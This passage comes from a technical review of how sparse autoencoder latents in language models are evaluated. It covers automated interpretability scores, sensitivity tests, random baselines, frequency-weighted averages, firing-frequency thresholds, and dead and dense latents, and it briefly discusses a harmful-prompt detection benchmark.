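A poor score may also reflect a poor explanation of a good latent. *DECODE* (2026) separates these cases, and reports that different explainer models often give contradictory explanations of the same latent. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) give a judge five passages, four of which activate the latent, and ask which one does not. On 56 latents from a small language model, the two researchers, acting as judges themselves, were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the activations were strongest. About one latent in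 seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same latents correlated with the human scores at about 0.85. This kind of test is fairer to a latent whose meaning is easy to recognise but has no name in English.

### High scores with low sensitivity

The examples that activate a latent do not show which ones it misses. To find those misses, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 passages that activated a latent, asked a language model to write ten new ones like them, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. They gave the language model no explanation of the latent, so a bad explanation could not lower the count.

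In a dictionary of about a million latents for the model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages a language model wrote to imitate their real examples, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. To check whether the language model had written bad imitations, people compared passages without knowing where they came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the latent.

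About 6% of well-scored latents therefore had serious gaps, and this is probably an underestimate. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples and those that stopped firing on shortened passages. These two filters removed 79% of latents at this width. The test also checks a latent only on close copies of its own examples. If a latent fired on Arabic in newspapers but not in poetry, and all its examples came from newspapers, it could get a perfect sensitivity score while missing much of what a person would call Arabic script.

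Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. One known cause is absorption, in which a specific latent fires instead of a general one on some inputs that fit both. Sensitivity had almost no correlation with firing frequency (−0.06), so frequency doesn't help identify the latents that miss inputs they should fire on.

### Random networks and random autoencoders

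Automated scores have a more basic weakness. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their language model and trained an autoencoder on the result. Its latents got a *higher* median automated score than those from the original model.

Many of the shuffled model's latents fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". An explanation like "the word *file*" is easy to write and predicts the activations almost perfectly. The remaining latents scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons. The two models did differ on a downstream test, in which Claude used the explanations to predict which tokens each latent makes more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the shuffled one.

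Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, especially in the larger models, trained and randomised networks got similar scores. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, which destroyed the information about which token it was. This may be because language is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and random layers preserve much of that structure.

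They also measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomised networks it stayed lower. So the two kinds of latent differ in a way the usual score doesn't measure.

A latent can meet the semi-local ideal without reflecting anything the network has learned. For example, a latent for the word "file" in a random network stands for one recognisable part of the input and fires neither constantly nor very rarely.

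Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, they trained the decoder directions but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72), and on editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

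The headline comparison makes the scores look less informative than they are. Automated interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires. The encoder determines this, and it was free to learn in both versions that restricted the decoder. The milder restriction, a cosine of at least 0.8, also let a decoder direction turn by about 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any other direction in a space this large. When the encoder directions were random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

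Their experiment on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because they knew the true directions. They built activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most frequent features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well with mostly wrong directions, at least when features occur independently, as they did here.

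### Averages that hide frequent latents

Researchers usually report the average score of a random sample of latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this can be badly misleading, and give an extreme example in which an autoencoder reads activations with $N$ dimensions and has $M$ latents, where $M$ is much larger than $N$. In this example, $M - N$ of the latents each fire on one particular pair of adjacent tokens (a bigram). The other $N$ latents reconstruct the activation on their own and are uninterpretable. The average score would be excellent because nearly all the latents are bigram detectors, but a person would learn very little from them about what the network represents on any given token.

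Their remedy is to weight each latent's score $s_i$ by its firing frequency $p_i$:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{1}{L_0}\sum_i p_i\, s_i$$

The second form follows because the firing frequencies add up to L0. The plain average is the expected score of a latent picked at random from the dictionary, while the weighted average is the expected score when we pick a random firing in the text and take its latent. The weighted average is closer to what a person encounters when reading the latents active on a sentence.

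In the earlier example of an autoencoder with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 50, 50 latents each fire on half of all tokens and the rest each fire on 0.15%. If the 50 frequent latents score 0 and all the others score 1, the plain average is 0.997. The average weighted by firing frequency is 0.5, because the 50 frequent latents account for half of all firings.

The choice of average also mattered on real autoencoders. When Smith and colleagues compared several designs, they found no clear pattern in the plain averages. In the weighted averages, interpretability generally fell as L0 rose, although it improved again at high L0 for autoencoders trained with an extra penalty on frequent latents.

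Latents can be weighted by how strongly they fire as well as how often, since a latent can fire often but weakly. Zhang and Wang use a latent's share of the total activation on each input, which they call dominance. Across hundreds of autoencoders with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten latents that fired most often in each autoencoder supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation. The most dominant latents were systematically less interpretable than the rest and more likely to duplicate one another.

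### A test with human participants

Most of the evidence so far comes from language models acting as judges or from researchers judging their own work. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, recruited 560 people online to compare neurons with dictionary directions in ResNet50, an image classifier. (Their title calls single neurons "local" and dictionary directions "distributed", which is nearly the reverse of how Thorpe's codes use the words.)

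Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers started from 80 neurons. For each one, they used non-negative matrix factorisation to break the layer's activity on the neuron's top 300 images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

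| Experiment | Participants analysed | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic task | 138 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Both groups of images from similar categories | 133 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Synthetic images added | 122 | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The second experiment controlled for a shortcut. If every strongly activating image shows a fish and every weakly activating one shows a dog, people can answer correctly without noticing what the neuron responds to. The advantage of dictionary directions remained under this control, and it was larger in deeper layers in all three experiments. Removing a dictionary direction also generally changed the classifier's output more than removing a neuron did.

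The differences are real but modest (five to nine percentage points), and the method was not a sparse autoencoder. The example images for each neuron or direction also came only from the top of its activation range, where even polysemantic neurons can look consistent. Colin and colleagues call the task a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group images correctly without being able to say what they have in common.

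### The harmful-intent test

If latents capture the concepts a network uses, they should be useful in practice. Smith and colleagues tested whether latents in Gemma 2 9B could help detect users who ask a chat model for something harmful. To make the task harder, they included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous instruction contains. They tested the detectors on new datasets with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

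Detectors based on a few latents did worse than an ordinary linear probe on prompts unlike the training data. They were expected to do better, because a few meaningful concepts should leave less room for fitting accidental patterns in that data. No single latent could fit even the training data. Detectors with about 20 latents fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. The linear probe, which used the full activation vector, was nearly perfect on both. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

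The latents did help reveal a flaw in the datasets. One of the best latents at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and similar flaws before running the final comparison, and the corrections also helped the linear probe.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to treating the result as a test of whether autoencoders find crisp concepts. He argued that even a perfect decomposition into understandable latents might not produce detectors that generalise better than a linear probe. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. The DeepMind side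 replied that the size of the gap is still evidence against autoencoders, whether because they missed the concept or because harmful intent is not one of the network's basic concepts.

Marks's objection is persuasive for the detectors built from a few latents. In a semi-local code, harmful intent could well be a combination of parts, such as a dangerous subject and a request for instructions, so we shouldn't expect a single latent to capture it. But his objection doesn't apply to the linear probes the team trained on the autoencoder's full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of latents. On the new prompts, these probes did worse than probes on the original activations, by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and 0.039 with the one trained further on chat data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most likely explanation is that the reconstruction had lost some of the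 information needed to recognise harmful intent.

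## Firing-frequency criteria and latents that fire too rarely

Automated scores take a lot of computation and can be high even for latents from a random network, so developers also check how often each latent fires. Most hope for frequencies in a middle range. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument that latents should be neither too specific nor too general. In the limiting case that Gao and colleagues described, an autoencoder with a latent for every activation vector reconstructs perfectly but explains nothing, because each latent only identifies one token. A latent that fires on many unrelated kinds of text is also uninformative, because its firing does not narrow down what the text contains.

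Both complaints are about what a latent responds to, and firing frequency is only a proxy for that. Bricken and colleagues trained on about 8 billion tokens, so a latent that fired on just one of them would have a frequency of about $10^{-10}$. A latent in *Llama Scope* fires only on text about Brexit, which is also rare in most collections but includes any number of different sentences. Among frequent latents, even a flawless one for nouns would fire constantly. The argument works against the two extremes, but it gives no reason for any particular cutoff.

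### Published thresholds

Developers still need numerical criteria, and *Llama Scope* uses two to check whether training has gone well. About 10% of latents should be silent over 100,000 tokens, and fewer than 2% should fire on more than a tenth of tokens. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for rewriting a text so that it activates a chosen latent. It leaves out very frequent and very rare latents because results for latents that are almost always or almost never active would be hard to interpret.

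Olmo and colleagues reported the median firing frequency for three autoencoder designs trained on GPT-2 small, but set no threshold. The first was an ordinary TopK autoencoder. The second, the gradient design, chooses its active latents partly by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. The third, the end-to-end design, is trained to preserve those predictions instead of the model's activations.

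| Source | Autoencoders | Figure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama Scope* | 32,768 or 131,072 latents, L0 of 50 | About 10% of latents silent over 100,000 tokens | Checking training |
| *Llama Scope* | The same | Under 2% of latents firing on more than a tenth of tokens | Checking training |
| Graham and colleagues | 16,384 latents (Gemma 2 2B) | Excluded above 2% and below 0.001%; "low" is under 0.1%, "high" over 0.5% | Choosing latents to test |
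| Graham and colleagues | 131,072 latents (Llama 3.1 8B) | Same exclusions; "low" is under 0.012%, "high" over 0.061% | Choosing latents to test |
| Olmo and colleagues | Three designs, L0 of 32 | Medians of 0.24% (gradient), 0.43% (TopK) and 1.10% (end-to-end) | Description |

These figures are conventions that suit particular dictionaries. The TopK autoencoders in *Llama Scope* could not exceed its 2% limit even if training went badly, because with an L0 of 50, fewer than 500 latents can fire on more than a tenth of tokens. Five hundred latents would be 1.5% of the narrower dictionary and 0.4% of the wider one. The limit could only detect a problem in autoencoders with a higher L0, such as the older L1 ones used for comparison in the paper, whose L0 was around 150.

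The limits on rare latents depend just as much on the dictionary. In the sparsest of the million-latent autoencoders from McDougall and colleagues, the average latent has a firing frequency right at the *ContextBench* cut-off of 0.001%.

Whether such a latent looks silent is partly luck. If a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the chance that it never fires in a sample of $N$ tokens is

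$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}.$$

With $p = 0.001\%$ and $N = 100{,}000$, this is $e^{-1}$, or 37%. A million-latent dictionary whose latents all fired at this rate would fail the 10% test by a wide margin, even if nothing was wrong with any of them.

The actual chance that a latent never fires in a sample is higher, because its firings cluster within articles. An article about Brexit might activate the Brexit latent ten times, while thousands of other articles never activate it. If a latent with a frequency of 0.001% fires ten times in each article that activates it, a sample of 100,000 tokens contains an average of only 0.1 such articles, so the chance that the latent never fires is about 90%.

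Graham and colleagues partly allowed for this dependence on the dictionary. The Llama dictionary is eight times as wide as the Gemma one, so they divided the boundaries of their bands by about eight for Llama, but kept the same exclusion limits for both. Dividing by width alone is correct only if L0 is the same for both dictionaries.

Their data also show that a latent's frequency reveals little about its content. They sorted 205 latents by frequency, by the variety of words that activate them, and by whether they fire on single tokens or across whole passages. Each property had three levels, and they found at least two latents for each of the 27 combinations. Thirteen latents were frequent but fired on single tokens with little variety, as a latent for the word "I" would. Five were rare but fired across whole passages on a wide variety of words. Because the researchers picked the latents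 by hand, the counts show only that these combinations exist, not how common each one is.

The medians from Olmo and colleagues need care too. In a dictionary of $M$ latents with median frequency $m$, at least half of the latents fire on a fraction $m$ of tokens or more. Their frequencies alone add up to at least $mM/2$, and this cannot exceed L0, so

$$M \le \frac{2 L_0}{m}.$$

With an L0 of 32 and a median firing frequency of 1.10%, the end-to-end design could have at most about 5,800 latents, but the dictionaries in the paper's sparsity comparison had 15,360. Olmo and colleagues took their frequencies from a sample of latents, which probably left out many of those that fire least often.

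They also asked three people to judge whether latents had a single meaning, without knowing which design each came from. The raters found the gradient and TopK latents about equally interpretable, although the median firing frequency was nearly twice as high for TopK. They rated the end-to-end latents slightly lower. Within this range, frequency seems to have little effect on interpretability, though the designs also differ in other ways.

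### The frequency histogram

A median or mean reveals little about the shape of the distribution, so researchers plot a histogram of firing frequencies. They use a logarithmic scale, where each step along the axis is a tenfold change in frequency, because some latents fire on a tenth of tokens and others on one in ten million.

Word frequencies are a useful guide to what a healthy histogram of firing frequencies should look like. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the word of rank $r$ appears $1/r$ times as often as the most common word. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, on models built for document search, and counted how many documents in a large collection activated each latent. The counts were also roughly Zipfian, except that the most frequent latents fired in nearly every document and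 the counts for the rest fell less steeply with rank than word frequencies do.

Some flattening at the top is unavoidable. If the firing frequencies of $M$ latents followed Zipf's law exactly, with $p_1$ the frequency of the most common one, they would add up to

$$L_0 = p_1\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M}\right) \approx p_1(\ln M + 0.58).$$

For 32,768 latents, the bracketed term is about 11, so an L0 of 16 would require the most common latent to fire on 146% of tokens. Since no latent can fire on more than 100% of tokens, less common latents must fire more often than the formula predicts.

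Under Zipf's law, about $p_1/f$ latents have a frequency above $f$, so each tenfold range of frequencies contains ten times as many latents as the range above it. Most latents in a good dictionary would therefore be rare, and a large number of rare latents is not a sign of failure.

Clavié and colleagues also provide some evidence that rare latents carry useful information. They fed the latents into BM25, a standard search formula that treats each latent as if it were a word. If $n$ of $N$ documents contain a term, BM25 gives it the weight

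$$\log \frac{N - n + 0.5}{n + 0.5},$$

which is about 9 for a term in one document out of 10,000 and zero for a term in half of them. Search with this weighting did better than the original scoring method for two of the three models (0.474 against 0.415 and 0.526 against 0.521, on a scale from 0 to 1) and worse for the third (0.500 against 0.547). Scoring the same latents by a plain dot product, with no allowance for rarity, did not work well.

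### The ultralow cluster

By contrast, many of the histograms that Bricken and colleagues drew in 2023 had two separate peaks. In their main example, one peak was near $10^{-5}$, or one token in 100,000, and the other near $10^{-7}$, or one in ten million. They called the latents around the lower peak the ultralow density cluster. They reported, anecdotally and without measuring it, that almost all the latents around the upper peak were interpretable and almost none of those in the ultralow density cluster were.

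A latent with a frequency of $10^{-7}$ would fire about 800 times in 8 billion training tokens, so this frequency does not mean that these latents had memorised single tokens. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the cluster was an artefact of training the autoencoder rather than a property of the language model. They came to judge training runs by how many latents fell outside the cluster and how often the rarest of those fired. In wide dictionaries with a strong sparsity penalty, the cluster overlapped in frequency with the other latents, but they could still separate the two groups by also plotting each latent's bias and how closely its encoder and decoder directions matched.

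Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reproduced the main results on another one-layer language model. About 60% of his latents were in an ultralow cluster, compared with 7% in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely. He classed latents as ultralow if their firing frequency was below $10^{-4}$, a threshold that would also have included the higher-frequency, interpretable peak in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary. A threshold that separates good latents from bad ones in one dictionary can therefore discard good latents in another.

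Nanda's other findings about the cluster are better evidence of an artefact than the firing frequencies are. The latents had nearly the same encoder direction, with 97.5% of them having a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average. They therefore tended to fire together, and on one input 95% of them did. Each latent fired rarely, but on the few tokens where they fired, the code was not sparse. In effect, thousands of latents encoded one number, the strength of the activation along a single direction. Removing them reduced the share of the layer's contribution that the autoencoder recovered only from 92% to 91%.

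Their decoder directions, by contrast, looked random. *Dying Features in Dictionary Learning*, by Templeton, Batson and Henighan, mentions this and adds that the cluster took up most of the latents in very wide autoencoders. That made it a practical obstacle to training larger dictionaries.

Nanda found the same shared encoder direction when he trained again from different random starting points, which seems to count against the artefact explanation. This led him to suspect that the direction reflected something real about the language model, but he could not work out what it meant. When he trained an autoencoder whose encoder directions had to be perpendicular to it, an ultralow cluster formed again around a new shared direction.

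The sparsity penalty may reconcile these observations. On a token where latent $i$ fires, an L1 penalty changes its encoder direction $w_i$ in each training step by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\lambda x,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty and $x$ the activation vector. For a useful latent, the reconstruction error pushes back. A latent with a random decoder direction has little to gain from firing, so the penalty wins and its encoder turns away from the typical activation vector. All useless latents would then turn the same way. They would do so from any starting point, because the typical activation depends on the model and the text. The direction could be a real property of the model even though the crowd of latents along it was an artefact. This is only a conjecture, and it does not readily explain why a new shared direction appeared once the first was ruled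 out.

### Dead latents

On this account, latents in the ultralow cluster are on their way to becoming dead, meaning that they never fire on a large sample. Bricken and colleagues reported that more of them died with longer training, which is consistent with this account. In the most common designs, a dead latent has no way to recover. If its activation is zero on every token, a small change to its encoder or decoder direction does not affect the reconstruction or the penalty, so training leaves both directions unchanged.

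How many latents count as dead depends on the size of the sample:

| Source | Sample with no firing | Frequency at which a working latent has a 37% chance of looking dead |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama Scope* | 100,000 tokens | 1 in 100,000 |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity* | 10 million tokens | 1 in 10 million |
| Bricken and colleagues | About 102 million tokens | 1 in 102 million |

A latent from the ultralow cluster, firing once in ten million tokens, would almost certainly be silent in the first test and fire in the last.

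The middle row comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. About 2% of latents were dead in the 1-million-latent dictionary, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. That left roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so the largest dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents.

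A low L0 also leaves more latents dead. In the TopK autoencoders that Olmo and colleagues trained, the dead share was 98% at an L0 of 3, 81% at 10, 43% at 32 and 26% at 64. They counted a latent as dead after only five silent batches. This criterion explains part of the trend, because at a lower L0 the average working latent fires less often and is more likely to miss five batches in a row. But a lower L0 probably also increases the number of latents that are truly dead. A TopK autoencoder trains only the $k$ strongest latents on each token, so a smaller $k$ leaves more latents untrained.

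Bricken and colleagues dealt with dead latents by resampling, which means giving them new directions during training:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, they listed the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. They measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 activation vectors.
3. For each dead latent they drew one of these vectors at random, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss, so that badly reconstructed vectors were the likeliest choices.
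4. They pointed the latent's encoder and decoder directions along that vector. The new encoder direction was only a fifth as long as the average for live latents, so that the latent would fire weakly at first and not disturb the others.
5. They set the encoder bias to zero and cleared the optimiser's record of past updates for the changed weights.

Resampling dead latents this way left more latents outside the ultralow cluster and lowered the total loss. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and resampling too often made training fail. Nanda had instead reset his dead latents to random weights, and he suggested that this might be why his ultralow cluster was much larger.

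Later methods mostly try to keep latents alive from the start. *Llama Scope* initializes each encoder direction to match its decoder direction, so that every latent initially responds to what it adds to the reconstruction. It also starts with 4,096 active latents per token and lowers the number to 50 over the first tenth of training. When training used 50 from the beginning, some latents did not fire until halfway through. These changes made dead latents rare enough that *Llama Scope* omits Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss. That loss trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, so that they receive updates even though they never fire.

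### Which rare concepts get a latent

Better training removes dead latents and the ultralow cluster, but a dictionary can still lack latents for concepts the network represents. A latent for a concept lowers the loss only on tokens where the concept occurs. If two concepts contribute equally to the activations when present, a latent for the one that occurs ten times as often lowers the average loss ten times as much.

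We can roughly predict the frequency cut-off by assuming that concept frequencies follow Zipf's law and that the autoencoder's $M$ working latents represent the $M$ most common concepts. If the most common concept has frequency $p_1$, the rarest concept with a latent has frequency $p_1/M$. Since $p_1$ is below 1, the cut-off should be somewhat lower than $1/M$.

Templeton and colleagues observed roughly this in 2024, using lists of concepts such as chemical elements and cities. In each of their three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is less than one mention in every 12 million tokens.

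Even that dictionary had no latent for many things that Claude 3 Sonnet could recall. When asked, the model could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. It is also not always a fault in the dictionary, because in a semi-local code several latents can together represent a borough. But latents for "London" and "local government" would be active for every borough, so some other part of the code would have to distinguish them.

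In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) changed the training text instead of the autoencoder's width. A disease that comes up once in ten million tokens on the web might come up once in ten thousand in medical exam questions, which would be well above the cut-off. They trained JumpReLU autoencoders on Gemma 2 activations from about 195,000 medical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens) and compared them with general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders of the same widths. The medical autoencoders explained 15 to 20 percentage points more of the variance.

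The medical dictionary had latents for infectious mononucleosis, the hair cells of the inner ear, and a test for distinguishing bacterial species. Examples from the general-purpose dictionary included latents for "often", forms of the verb "get", and the articles "a" and "an". These general-purpose examples scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on automated interpretability, as high as most of the medical ones, so the score did not reflect how much more useful the medical dictionary was to a doctor.

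O'Neill and colleagues also fitted a linear map to predict the autoencoders' reconstruction error from the original activation vector. If such a map works well, the error probably contains directions that latents could have represented but didn't. The map worked less well for the medical autoencoders, which suggests that they had missed fewer features. However, medical training produces a narrow dictionary. It would not produce latents for the London boroughs, for example. General-purpose training can also miss features that matter in other settings. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders trained on ordinary web text had no latents for a chat model's refusals, while those trained on chat data did.

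Rare latents can also be the most specific ones in a dictionary. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structures from amino acid sequences. They first compared latents that fired often and found almost none with a clear meaning. They then gave a language model Paulo and Belrose's odd-one-out test on 141 latents that fired less often, between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency, using stretches of protein instead of text. The language model was right at least half the time on 17 of these latents (12%), compared with the 20% accuracy expected from guessing.

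This is modest support for preferring rarer latents. Jedryszek and Crook chose the lower band after the first comparison had found nothing, and most latents in that band failed too. The dictionary has only 2,048 latents with 256 active at a time, so its mean firing frequency is 12.5%. A latent with that frequency would count as dense, and "low" here is relative to that mean. The judge also relied mostly on which amino acid each latent fired on. A simple rule based only on the amino acid did slightly better than the judge and passed 16 of the same 17 latents.

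Some of the latents nevertheless matched rare, specific biological patterns. Several fired on amino acids that hold zinc atoms in place. Another fired on the amino acid histidine within a three-part sequence found in enzymes called kinases. That sequence occurred only 23 times among about 196,000 amino acids, and the latent fired on the histidine in nine of them. That is 114 times the rate expected by chance.

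Reappearance in separately trained dictionaries does not reliably distinguish real latents from artefacts. When the researchers trained again from other starting points, the decoder directions of the zinc and kinase latents had only weak counterparts, with average cosine similarities between 0.21 and 0.41, and a filter that required 0.5 would have discarded them all. Yet the encoder direction of Nanda's ultralow cluster, which nobody could interpret, came back every time. In these cases, checking the latents against known biology and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became without them were better guides to which rare latents to keep.

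## Latents that fire too often

Dense latents, which fire on more than a tenth of tokens, are hard to overlook because they turn up in almost every sentence. Many researchers regard them as a defect. They argue that autoencoders learn dense latents in large numbers, that nobody can interpret them, that they come from the training method rather than the network, and that developers should therefore remove them. The evidence is different for each claim.

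### How many there are

Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted the dense latents in the 131,072-latent dictionaries they trained on Gemma 2 9B. Even at the highest L0 they tried, fewer than 79 latents (under 0.06%) were dense. At the lowest L0s, almost none were.

Dense latents make up a larger share of the active latents on a given token than of the dictionary. If 75 latents each fire on a quarter of tokens, nearly 19 of them are active on an average token. L0 was below 100 in all of these autoencoders, so a person reading the active latents would keep seeing the same few.

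The count also depends on the autoencoder's design and on how often a latent must fire to be counted. JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders had more dense latents than Gated autoencoders, an earlier design that also switches latents off below a threshold but trains with an L1 penalty. When the count included all latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens, Gated autoencoders had about as many as JumpReLU autoencoders, and considerably more at high L0.

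Latents that fire often are a small group in more recent autoencoders, but some early ones had far more of them. In *some open source dictionaries and dictionary learning*, Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller released autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. In the layer 3 dictionary of 8,192 latents, an average of 175 fired on each token. A quarter of the dictionary (2,041 latents) fired on more than 3.8% of tokens, and those latents supplied about 135 of the 175 firings.

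### Why an L0 penalty permits them

Take a latent whose decoder direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with any other active latent. If it fires with activation $z$, it removes $z^2$ from the squared error and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty. Firing lowers the loss whenever

$$z^2 > \lambda.$$

This comparison concerns a single token, so it does not depend on how often the latent fires on others. If the latent measures a quantity that is large on half of all tokens, it will fire on that half.

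Over a whole text, the penalty depends only on L0, not on how the firings are spread among the $M$ latents. Suppose two autoencoders each have 1,000 latents and an L0 of 10. In the first, every latent fires on 1% of tokens. In the second, ten latents each fire on 50% of tokens and together account for half of the L0, while the other 990 each fire on about 0.5%. The penalty is the same for both, so training will favor whichever reconstructs better. Smith and colleagues point out that much the same is true of TopK, which fixes the number of active latents directly.

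Their remedy was to add a term that depends on the square of each latent's firing frequency $p_i$. In the notation used here, the new penalty is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right) = L_0 + \frac{1}{p_0}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^2.$$

The constant $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the squared term becomes as large as the ordinary one. With $p_0$ at 10%, the two autoencoders are no longer equal:

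| | Even | Uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of frequencies (L0) | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of squared frequencies | 0.10 | 2.53 |
| Quadratic-frequency penalty | 11.0 | 35.3 |

A penalty on the squares alone would be simpler, but it would also disturb the rare latents. The sum of squares equals

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^2 = M\left(\bar{p}^2 + \text{variance of the } p_i\right),$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the mean frequency. With the mean fixed, the only way to lower this sum is to make all the frequencies more alike, which is wrong for a dictionary that needs latents for both nouns and Brexit. Keeping the ordinary term avoids most of the problem. The cost of one more firing is then proportional to $1 + 2p_i/p_0$, which is 1.1 for a latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens and 11 for one that fires on 50%.

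JumpReLU autoencoders can train with this penalty because they already estimate how a small change in each latent's threshold affects how often it fires. A TopK autoencoder has no sparsity penalty to modify, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found it hard to see how to reduce its dense latents.

### What dense latents respond to

On average, frequent latents are harder to interpret. Smith and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores fell as firing frequency rose, at every level of sparsity. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found dense latents less interpretable, though the difference shrank in sparser autoencoders. Marks described four random latents from the Pythia dictionary, all below the frequent group:

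- One that fired on 0.3% of tokens responded to the line break that ends the "field of the invention" section in patents.
- One at 0.9% responded to "is" in "this is".
- One at 2.6% seemed to mark the last token of long words in file and variable names.
- One at 3.5% responded to LaTeX terms, parts of web addresses and other text with no obvious connection.

Most interpretability studies use random samples of latents, which rarely include dense ones. If 0.06% of latents are dense, a sample of 1,000 contains 0.6 of them on average.

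*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, looks at the dense latents directly. They worked with published dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B, and sorted dense latents into six classes with automated tests:

| Class | What the latents track | Test | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, whole text in all layers |
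| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with a score above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) | Early layers |
| Context-binding | A main idea of the current text | Over 75% of changes under steering go the intended way | Middle layers |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens most affected share a first letter | Last layer |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over a fifth of the encoder direction lies in the ten weakest output directions | Last layers |
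| Principal component | The direction along which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | Various layers |

It makes sense for a network to represent position on every token, since predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the token is. The paragraph latents also seemed to track real paragraphs, because they did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had inserted for formatting.

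In the last layer, 114 latents passed the alphabet test, and 21 of them were dense. One dense latent, for R, fired on 16% of tokens. Of the 100 tokens it affected most, 98 began with R. A narrower latent for "br" does the same kind of job but fired on only 0.6% of tokens, so it is not dense.

Nullspace latents can make the model less certain of the next token, though they look meaningless if we only read the text they fire on. The model multiplies its final activation by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token, and these latents lie along directions that the matrix maps almost to zero. Adding to the activation along one of these directions barely changes the scores directly, but it makes the vector longer. The model rescales the vector to a standard length just before computing the scores, so everything else in the vector shrinks. This moves the scores closer together, which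 makes the model less certain. One pair of these latents correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. Removing the pair lowered the entropy, and the effect was much weaker when the researchers kept the rescaling factor fixed, as we would expect from this mechanism.

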